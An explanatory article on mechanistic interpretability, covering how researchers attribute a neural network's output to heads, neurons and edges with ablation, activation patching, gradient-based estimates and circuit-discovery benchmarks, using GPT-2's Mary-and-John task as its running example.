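# Interpretability limits of neural networks: attributing a network's output to specific internal parts

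## What are the parts of a neural network, and what does it mean for one to affect the output?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent text, an image or a shopper's history, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and outputs a prediction. Interpretability is the study of what these networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks inside the network. One of its basic tasks is component attribution, which means scoring each internal part by its effect on the output. This requires agreeing on what a part is and what counts as an effect.

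### How the weights get their values

Training sets a network's weights. For a language model, the kind of network that most of this research concerns, training starts with random weights and a large body of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word. A formula turns the probability of the word that came next in the text into a single score, and an algorithm works out which small change to each weight would improve that score. All the weights then change together, and the cycle repeats many times. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, both explain that engineers design the rules of this process but not the behaviours that result.

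Training scores the network as a whole, and nothing in the procedure assigns grammar to the third layer or names to the ninth. If different parts have different functions after training, those functions arose because they happened to improve the score, and researchers have to find them.

### One prompt, from words to scores

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it as a simple test case. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

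The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt makes fourteen. For each token the network looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 each of these vectors has 768 entries, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). They are the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors, one for each token, that passes through the whole network. GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, and each block adds two things to the stream:

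stream after the block = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this picture standard. It describes the residual stream as doing no processing of its own. Layers "read" from the stream by multiplying it by some of their weights, and "write" to it by adding a result. The values computed along the way are called activations, and they change with each input while the weights stay the same.

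The attention output is itself the sum of the outputs of twelve attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information from one token to another. For the last token of the prompt, "to", the head computes a vector called a query, and for every token so far it computes two more, a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that token gets, and the shares add up to one. The head then averages the values, weighted by those shares, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at "to". Wang and colleagues found a few heads in late layers that, on average, gave 0.59 of their attention at "to" to the name that should come next, and copied it. Through these heads, "Mary", the second token of the prompt, influences the prediction made at "to", the fourteenth.

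The second half of a block is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's 768 numbers by a weight matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry that brings most negative values to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Elhage and colleagues give four neurons per stream dimension as the typical ratio, which makes 3,072 per block here. GPT-2 small therefore has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) counts 7,087,872 weights in each block, or about 85 million across all twelve.

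After the last block, the network rescales the stream at "to" and multiplies it by one more matrix. This gives each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

To study a part's effect, researchers also need to measure the output as a single number and record how it changes when the part changes. Wang and colleagues used two such measures. The first was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The second was the probability of the correct name, which averaged 49%. A part that raised both names' logits equally would leave the first measure unchanged but increase the second, because words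 like "the" or "her" would become less probable. So a claim that some head "matters for this sentence" is incomplete unless it specifies which measure the head is supposed to affect.

### Why reading the numbers is not enough

Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 small can print all of its weights and every activation on any prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that this situation is odd by the standards of causal research, because the investigator knows the whole mechanism with certainty, down to single parameters, yet those parameters have no obvious meaning. Some of the numbers could not have an obvious meaning even in principle. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, which mixes all 768 of its coordinates, would not change the network's behavior if the matrices around it were rotated to match. Coordinate 212 is then no more a natural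 unit than any of the mixtures that could replace it.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They sampled weights from the MLP layers of several small networks, set each to zero in turn, and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for the contexts in which that weight seemed to matter. A rule passed if restoring the weight only in those contexts recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most a quarter. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 12% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed on the text used to write it. This fell to 5% on new text, and to 0.4% when a rule had to pass reliably on ten further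 samples. On that strictest test, two networks trained to have nearly all their weights at zero reached 15% and 9.6%.

The test was fairly lenient in that it required explaining only when a weight matters, not what it computes. But it may be too strict for ordinary networks, where single weights have minute effects and a larger part could have a describable role even if none of its weights does. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of parts that researchers use, including whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, and directions that span many neurons. It describes the choice among these as an open problem, with a trade-off between how easily people can understand a unit and how much computation it takes to find.

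### An effect is a comparison between two runs

A head can activate strongly on the Mary prompt, and the network can answer "Mary", without the head having affected the answer, because later layers might not use what the head wrote. Mueller and colleagues base the notion of an effect on the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. For a network, this means asking what the measured output would have been if the part had taken another value.

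The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Write *x* for the input, *A* for the part, *a* for the activation it normally takes on *x*, and *Y*(*x*) for the measured output. Then

*Y*(*x* | do(*A* = *a′*))

is the measured output on the same input when the researcher overrides *A* and forces it to the value *a′*. Everything upstream of *A* stays as it was, and everything downstream recomputes from the new value. The "do" marks the difference between forcing a value and waiting for one. A researcher could instead collect prompts on which *A* happens to equal *a′*, but those prompts would differ from the first one in many other ways, any of which might explain a different answer.

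Researchers can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing one thing between the runs, and the difference in output is the exact effect of that change on that network for that prompt. Medicine and economics don't allow this kind of comparison. For example, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

The notation doesn't specify the replacement value, *a′*. Replacing a head's output with a vector of zeros compares the network with one that lacks the head. Wang and colleagues mostly preferred replacement values from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which compares the network with one where the head still performs its usual function but on the wrong names. Both comparisons are legitimate, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same result.

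### Direct and total effect

A change in one part can reach the output by several routes. For example, an invented network has a residual stream and two parts, *A* and *B*, and *Y* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The input embedding contributes 1 to *Y*, and *A* adds 2. *B* comes later, takes *A*'s output as input, and adds half of *A*'s contribution, which is 1, so *Y* is 4. If *A* is forced to zero, *Y* falls to 1 when *B* is allowed to respond, but only to 2 when *B* is held at its old value.

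| Run | *A* adds | *B* adds | *Y* | Change in *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2 | 1 | 4 | |
| do(*A* = 0), *B* recomputes | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 (total effect) |
| do(*A* = 0, *B* = 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 (direct effect) |

McGrath and colleagues define the two quantities for networks of any size. With *M* for all the other parts and *m*(*x*) for the values they normally take on *x*,

total effect = *Y*(*x* | do(*A* = *a′*)) − *Y*(*x*)

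direct effect = *Y*(*x* | do(*A* = *a′*, *M* = *m*(*x*))) − *Y*(*x*)

In the example, the remaining −1 is the indirect effect, which travels through *B*. The total effect can also be smaller in magnitude than the direct effect. If *B* instead subtracted half of whatever *A* added, the direct effect of removing *A* would still be −2, but the total effect would be −1.

Total effects also work poorly as shares of the output. In the table's network, forcing *B* to zero lowers *Y* by 1. Adding this to *A*'s total effect, which already includes *B*'s contribution, gives 4, although the two parts together supplied only 3. Direct effects do add up correctly here, and McGrath and colleagues show that the same is true for the logits of a real transformer, provided the final rescaling factor stays fixed.

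In the Mary prompt, only parts that write to the stream at the last token, "to", can directly affect the prediction. A head that detects the repetition of "John" at the second "John" may be essential, but it can only affect the prediction through a later head that carries the result to the last token. When Wang and colleagues looked for heads with a direct effect, they found only a handful, all in the last few layers. Three of them (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, by layer and then head, counting from zero) increased the logit difference in favour of the correct name, and two others (10.7 and 11.10) reduced it. Their definition of a direct effect was a little looser than the one above, because they kept the other heads fixed but let the MLPs respond.

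Papers also differ in their terminology. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for what McGrath and colleagues call the "total effect" of a part, with the sign reversed.

### Attribution to inputs and to training data

Other researchers use "attribution" for different questions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three kinds and argue that they share most of their techniques. Feature attribution scores the pieces of the input, and might show that the token "Mary" mattered more than "store". As Barez and colleagues note, it does not show what the network did with that token to reach the answer. Data attribution scores the training examples, and is used to find which texts made the network good at such sentences. Component attribution is used to find which heads, neurons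 or layers produced the answer on this run.

### A ranking model chosen for its revenue

The same questions come up for an online shop that uses a neural network to score every product for each visitor and lists the products in that order. Suppose the shop trains several versions, shows each to a share of its visitors for a month, and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue. This selection acts on the whole network, as training does. It favours whatever the winning version computes, without showing which part of that computation brought in the extra revenue.

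The owner would like to know which parts of the network increase revenue, to learn whether the gain will last when the season or stock changes and whether a cheaper model would do as well. A customer would want to know whether the top product is there because it suits them, or because some part of the network responds to signs that they are in a hurry and unlikely to compare prices. A regulator might ask whether any part acts as a proxy for age or ethnicity, or moves the shop's own brand above rival brands, and would want an answer that holds up when the shop disputes it.

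All three are asking for component attribution. For some of their questions, the measured output can be the score the network gives a product, which anyone with the weights can recompute under any intervention. The owner's measured output is revenue, which also depends on what shoppers do after seeing the list.

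## How do researchers measure what one part does?

Overriding one part and running the network again gives an exact effect, but with thousands of parts and many prompts this becomes slow. Researchers have therefore also developed faster estimates, some of which can be badly wrong. A tiny network is enough to show how. It has two parts, with activations *h*₁ and *h*₂, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1)

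ReLU returns its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Both parts equal 1 on the input of interest, so *y* = 1. Both equal −1 on a second input used for comparison, so *y* = 0.

### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest method changes nothing in the network. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logits computed from it split into one term per part. If a head added the vector *a* at the last token, its term in the "Mary" minus "John" logit difference is

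*a* · (*u*_Mary − *u*_John)

where the two *u*'s are the vectors for those names in the matrix that turns the stream into logits. A single forward pass (one run from input to output) is enough to score every part.

Direct logit attribution scores only a part's direct effect. In the tiny network, *h*₁ and *h*₂ reach *y* only through the ReLU, so the method gives them no score. Wang and colleagues also left out the rescaling step just before the logits when they projected head outputs onto the two names. This put their numbers on the wrong scale, although rougher attempts to include the step led to similar results.

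### Ablation

Ablation replaces a part's activation with a fixed value, often zero, to measure the part's total effect on the output. Setting *h*₁ to 0 gives *y* = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, an effect of −1. Setting *h*₂ to 0 instead has the same effect. The two effects add up to −2, even though the original output was only 1, because removing either part eliminates the whole output.

Each part needs its own forward pass, so scoring the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one prompt takes 145 passes, including the unaltered one. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results in practice, perhaps because later parts rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many sentences. Their sentences each had three unrelated names. The average keeps the information those sentences have in common and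 removes the rest.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second, "corrupted" input that differs from the "clean" one in a single respect. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the example of "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", with the measured output being the probability of "are" minus that of "is". The researcher stores the part's activation on the corrupted input and inserts it into the clean run:

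effect = *Y*(clean | do(*A* = *a*_corrupted)) − *Y*(clean)

The two sentences differ only in the number of keys, so a large effect suggests that the part carries information about number rather than about cabinets or English grammar in general.

In the tiny network, patching *h*₁ = −1 into the clean run gives ReLU(−1 + 1 − 1) = 0, so the effect is again −1. Researchers can also patch from the clean run into the corrupted one to see how much of the clean output returns. Here that gives ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0, so none of it returns. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the first direction as a measure of necessity and the second as a measure of sufficiency. By those measures, *h*₁ is necessary but not sufficient. This is correct because the network outputs 1 only when both parts are on.

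Patching takes as many runs as ablation, plus one to store the corrupted activations. Exact patching of every head in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, took Vaidyanathan and colleagues 97 minutes on their slowest task. Measuring connections takes more runs. To find out which head's output matters to which later part, a researcher needs a separate run for every pair (an "edge"), and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

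### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one calculation. The gradient of the measured output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes very slightly. A single backward pass, the same procedure that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every part at once. Multiplying it by the full difference between the two activations gives an estimate of the patching effect:

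estimate = (*a*_corrupted − *a*_clean) · ∂*Y*/∂*a*, with the gradient taken on the clean run

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections by multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the gradient at the receiving part's input.

The estimate can be wrong because the gradient describes only how *y* changes near the clean value. At *h*₁ = 1 the slope of *y* is 1, and the difference between the two activations is −2, so the estimate is −2. The true effect is −1, because *y* reaches zero halfway and stays there. The method can also underestimate an effect. If *h*₁ started at −1, with *h*₂ still at 1, the slope would be 0, so the method would predict no effect from raising *h*₁ to 1, although *y* would rise from 0 to 1.

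Real networks contain many such bends, and the resulting errors can overwhelm the estimate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with exact patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, a larger version of GPT-2 small, using 100 pairs of Mary-and-John sentences. The correlation between the two methods was 0.006, so the estimates were useless for those parts.

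### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy from work on input attribution called integrated gradients. Instead of taking the gradient at one point, they average it over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. They call the result EAP-IG. For the edge from part *u* to part *v*,

estimate = (*a*_corrupted − *a*_clean) · average of ∂*Y*/∂*v* over *m* points on the path

where the activations are *u*'s outputs and the gradient is with respect to *v*'s input. In the tiny network, as *h*₁ goes from −1 to 1 with *h*₂ held at 1, the slope is 0 for the first half of the way and 1 for the second half. The average is ½, and −2 × ½ gives the right answer of −1. With five evenly spaced points, the number that Hanna and colleagues chose, the slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate is −1.2.

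In that calculation only *h*₁ changed, whereas EAP-IG blends the two inputs' embeddings, so every part changes at once. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ both rise steadily from −1 to 1, the ReLU switches on only in the last quarter of the path, and each part gets a score of −2 × ¼ = −½. The two scores add up to −1, the change in *y* when both parts change together, but neither matches the −1 that exact patching gives for one part alone. In cases like this one, EAP-IG divides up a joint effect, so it is not simply a more accurate version of attribution patching. The results on GPT-2 small are compatible with this. On all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried, the correlation between EAP-IG's scores and exact patching was above 0.8 and always higher than EAP's, but EAP-IG's numerical errors were not consistently smaller.

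Another version moves each layer's own activations along a path, which is closer to the calculation that gave −1. It repeats the averaging for every layer, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the network.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, uses the same formula as attribution patching and the same amount of computation, but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took this coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output backward through the network and splits it among the parts of each layer, ideally preserving the total. For a transformer, this mostly means computing the gradient as if the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the factor by which an activation function scales its input were constants.

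Suppose a layer divides a number by its own size, so that 2 becomes 1 and −2 becomes −1. A slight change to the 2 still gives 1, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching predicts that replacing 2 with −2 has no effect. RelP keeps the divisor fixed at 2, so it halves the input change of −4 and predicts −2, which is the actual change in the output. This kind of failure is common in transformers because they normalise the residual stream before every block.

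RelP does not improve the estimate in the ReLU example. A ReLU that is switched on multiplies its input by 1, and holding that factor constant gives the same slope as before, so RelP's estimate is also −2. Its advantage depends on where a network's bends are. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better on the residual stream across eight models, but the gains for attention outputs were smaller. Researchers using RelP also have to choose suitable rules for each type of layer. Although RelP matched exact patching well in one study, it is not interchangeable with EAP-IG. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores across six tasks and five models.

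### COAR

All the patching methods so far give each part a score for a change to that part, and none of them directly tests what happens when many parts go at once. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, made that the object of the exercise. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), removes a random set of parts, records the output, and repeats this many thousands of times for the same input. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

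output with some parts removed ≈ *b* + sum of *w*ᵢ over the parts that remain

The score of part *i* is its coefficient *w*ᵢ, its average contribution when a random selection of other parts is also removed. Removing a part here means setting its weights, rather than its activation, to zero.

Shah and colleagues always remove a fixed fraction of the parts. With only two parts, it makes more sense to weight all four combinations equally. *y* is 1 when both parts remain and 0 in the other three cases, so the best fit is *w*₁ = *w*₂ = ½ with *b* = −¼. The formula predicts ¾ with both parts present, ¼ with one and −¼ with neither. It is wrong in all four cases because no sum of separate contributions can reproduce a rule that requires both parts.

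Researchers hope that such errors largely cancel out in a network with thousands of parts. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Shah and colleagues treated each of 22,720 filters as a part and removed 5% of them at a time. The output they measured was the correct label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label. On new random sets, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of removing filters one at a time. A correlation of 0.65 still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, but COAR's scores were good enough to guide edits. Removing eight filters that COAR picked out cut the accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with little change elsewhere.

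Explaining each picture took 100,000 runs, and between 50,000 and 200,000 for the three networks in the paper's main results. The table lists the number of runs beside the scores for *h*₁.

| Method | Estimated change in *y* from altering *h*₁ | Cost for *n* parts on one input or pair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | no score | 1 forward pass |
| Ablation to zero | −1 | *n* + 1 forward passes |
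| Activation patching, corrupted into clean | −1 | *n* + 2 forward passes |
| Attribution patching | −2 | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| Averaged gradient, only *h*₁ moving | −1 | rises with the number of points and layers |
| EAP-IG, both parts moving | −½ | about *m* times attribution patching |
| RelP | −2 | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| COAR | −½ | tens of thousands of forward passes or more |

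### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small is the best-known use of these tools. They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing name, "Mary" in the earlier example, is the indirect object. The sentences came from 15 templates with random names, places and items. A simple rule solves all of them: list the names so far, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the network uses something like this rule, and which heads are involved.

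The researchers worked backward from the answer with a technique they called path patching, which patches a head's output only along chosen routes. They first patched each head's route to the logits and found the three heads that raise the correct name's logit and the two that lower it. They then looked for earlier heads that affected where those three heads attend. Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 made the three attend more to "John" and less to "Mary". Applying the same procedure to these four led to heads that detect the repeated name. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

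| Group | Works at | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first "John" | record which word came before |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | second "John" | detect the repetition by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
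| Name mover heads | "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | "to" | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues checked some of these functions separately. To test whether name movers copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's weights as though the head attended only to that name, and looked at the resulting logits. The same name was among the top five in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and found that position had the larger effect. The evidence was thinner for other groups, and they acknowledge skipping some checks on the duplicate token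 and induction heads for lack of time.

They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. To test minimality, they checked whether each head in the circuit was needed. For every head, they found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original size.

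The circuit did worse on completeness. If it includes everything the network uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network should damage both equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But the researchers also searched for the worst case and found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful as the larger circuit, so the researchers could not have told from faithfulness alone that anything was missing.

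The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the network finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs unexplained. Removing almost any single MLP did little harm, but removing all of those after the first layer together left the network unable to do the task.

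### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues chose each step of their search by hand, for one type of sentence in one small network. Later researchers automated the search. ACDC, an early tool from 2023, patches edges and keeps those whose effect exceeds a threshold. Most newer tools score all edges at once with a method such as EAP-IG and keep the highest. To test the result, the researcher gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value and computes

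faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(network) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the measured output and "nothing" means that every edge is corrupted. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone produces the same output as the whole network.

At first, researchers often judged these tools by whether they recovered the circuits that people had found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026) still includes such a test. Its method, which learns a mask over the network's parts, recovered the IOI circuit better than ACDC and the other methods compared, but ACDC did better on a task about comparing years. The hand-made IOI circuit is a doubtful standard, however, because it did poorly on completeness. Hanna and colleagues add that overlap with a hand-made circuit can hide serious failures. EAP's circuits share many parts with hand-made ones, yet for matching verbs to subjects in GPT-2 small they recovered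 none of the behaviour until they had a thousand edges, in part because EAP gave too little weight to the edge from the input to the first MLP. EAP has also done poorly on a newer model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.25 for EAP and 0.80 for EAP-IG on one task in a Qwen model. EAP-IG has since become a fairly standard choice, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit with more than a dozen discovery methods, recommends it as the default.

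A cleaner test uses networks that researchers have trained to contain a known circuit. On 16 such networks, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that about 75% of EAP-IG's errors were edges it missed rather than edges it wrongly included. The other two methods it tested had a similar pattern, so these tools seem mostly to leave out parts of the circuit, at least in networks of this kind.

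The main shared benchmark is *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It has four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small and three newer ones with up to eight billion weights. A method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upward, and two scores summarise faithfulness across those sizes. CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. CPR is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. For a fifth model, whose IOI circuit is known, the score is the chance that a method ranks a true edge above a false one.

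| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, IOI (CMD) | Llama-3.1, hard science questions (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

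EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average over all tasks. Exact patching, which the gradient methods approximate, did best on GPT-2 small, but surprisingly it was far behind on Qwen-2.5 and did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when most of them are corrupted together. The second reason also applies to EAP, so it cannot fully explain the gap.

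Benchmark scores have risen quickly since then. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which one team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, which brought circuits closer to the full network's behaviour on several tasks. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then took first place on MIB's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns scores by gradient descent instead of estimating the effect of each part. It repeatedly picks a random circuit size, lets the highest-scoring parts run mostly as normal while blending the rest with corrupted activations, and adjusts the scores so that the network still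 gives the right answer.

A CPR of 5.6 may not be a good result. A circuit that behaved exactly like the network at every size would score 1. A much higher score means that the circuit favors the right answer far more strongly than the network does, for example because it omits parts that make that answer less likely, as the negative name movers do in IOI. Such a circuit may be useful for finding which parts help, but it describes the network's behavior poorly. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and report a second measure based on how often the circuit favors the right answer.

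Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared other methods with their own, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of parts do the most damage when patched together. On MIB's twelve combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner's circuits had an average CMD of about 0.24. The circuits that Arora and colleagues had released averaged about 0.92, although they recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. In a separate comparison of attention heads only, on three models and five tasks, plain activation patching almost matched JuntaLearner when the researchers ranked heads by signed effect rather than by the size of the effect. On a scale where 1 is best and small circuits count for more, both methods averaged 0.59 for faithfulness, and they scored 0.64 and 0.65 for how much of the behaviour disappeared when the circuit's heads were patched. JuntaLearner's practical advantage was speed on the largest model,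 where it took 14 to 16 minutes and activation patching took 97.

These results all come from short prompts with a known right answer, usually a single token, and a matching corrupted version. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say their method does not yet handle free-form text or cases with no obvious corrupted input. A shop's ranking network would have the second problem, because someone would have to decide what the corrupted version of a visitor's history is.

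## Why do reasonable measurements of the same part disagree?

Researchers who measure the same part on the same prompt can get different scores without anyone making a mistake. They have to choose what replaces the part's activation, how to score the output, whether to damage a working run or repair a damaged one, and whether to count effects that pass through later parts.

The network from the previous section, *y* = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1), shows how much these choices matter. Suppose three quarters of its inputs set both parts to 1 and the rest set both to −1, so *h*₁ averages 0.5. On an input where both parts are 1, the normal output is 1. The table shows what happens when different values replace *h*₁.

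| Replacement for *h*₁ | Value | *y* | Change in *y* | Is *y* above 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −1 | changes to no |
| Value from the other kind of input | −1 | 0 | −1 | changes to no |
| Average over all inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | −½ | still yes |
| Constant that does the least harm overall | 1 | 1 | 0 | still yes |

Every entry is exact. Replacing the part's value with its average produces half the effect of replacing it with zero, and no measured effect if the researcher records only whether *y* is above 0.4.

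### The replacement value

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that adds the same vector on every prompt may therefore look essential under zero ablation, but mean-ablating it will have no effect.

The choice of replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a small transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program instead of learned from data. At each token, the program reports the fraction of x's in the text so far. The network uses one of its edges, from the input to an attention head, only for information about token positions. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from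 another input changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Replacing the value with zero erases the position information, so under that test the circuit must include the edge. Earlier researchers had treated the larger circuit, with the edge, as correct and found that three automated search methods failed to recover it fully. But those methods used values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and found that all three recovered the smaller circuit perfectly.

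Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that most replacement values mix two kinds of harm. One is deletion, the loss of information that the part carried about the input. They call the other spoofing, which means that the new value gives later parts false information. If a name mover receives its activation from a sentence about Alice, for example, it no longer promotes "Mary", but it also promotes "Alice". To reduce spoofing, they replace the part with the constant that does the least damage on average:

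*a*_opt = the value of *a* that minimises the average over *x* of *L*(*f*(*x* | do(*A* = *a*)), *f*(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's full output and *L* measures how far two outputs differ. The part's importance is the damage that remains when its output is replaced with the constant *a*_opt. No formula gives *a*_opt, so Li and Janson start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent.

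By definition, no replacement that ignores the input does less damage than optimal ablation. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the effect of optimal ablation for the median head or MLP was 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 33% of the effect of mean ablation, and 18% of the effect of substituting values from random other prompts. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure. They also compared each method's ranking of parts with the ranking from matched prompts that differ only in the names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for random prompts, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

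But a network may still use a part that scores low under optimal ablation, because the score measures how well the network could do without that part's information. In the table above, replacing *h*₁ with its best constant, 1, leaves every output unchanged because *h*₂ always carries the same information. Optimal ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is when researchers replace everything outside it, because they fit a separate constant for each replaced part to the task. For a circuit of 1,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation left 62% less error than mean ablation, and some of that gain could come from the fitting.

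Retests suggest that the replacement value matters less for some purposes than for others. Li and Subramani removed circuits made of heads and MLPs from five models, first replacing them with zeros and then with averages. The drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of parts. The first MLP ranked highest for recalling facts whether its replacement was zero, an average or a value from another prompt, but the sizes of the effects depended on which replacement was used.

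Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested fixed sets of heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, with eight replacement rules. The heads affected how the model's preference between two answer words shifted when a prompt contained more of one symbol and fewer of another. Under the least favourable rule, removing the heads eliminated between 52% and 81% of this shift, depending on the order of the symbols. The sets mattered under every rule, but none stayed above the 85% threshold used in the search for them.

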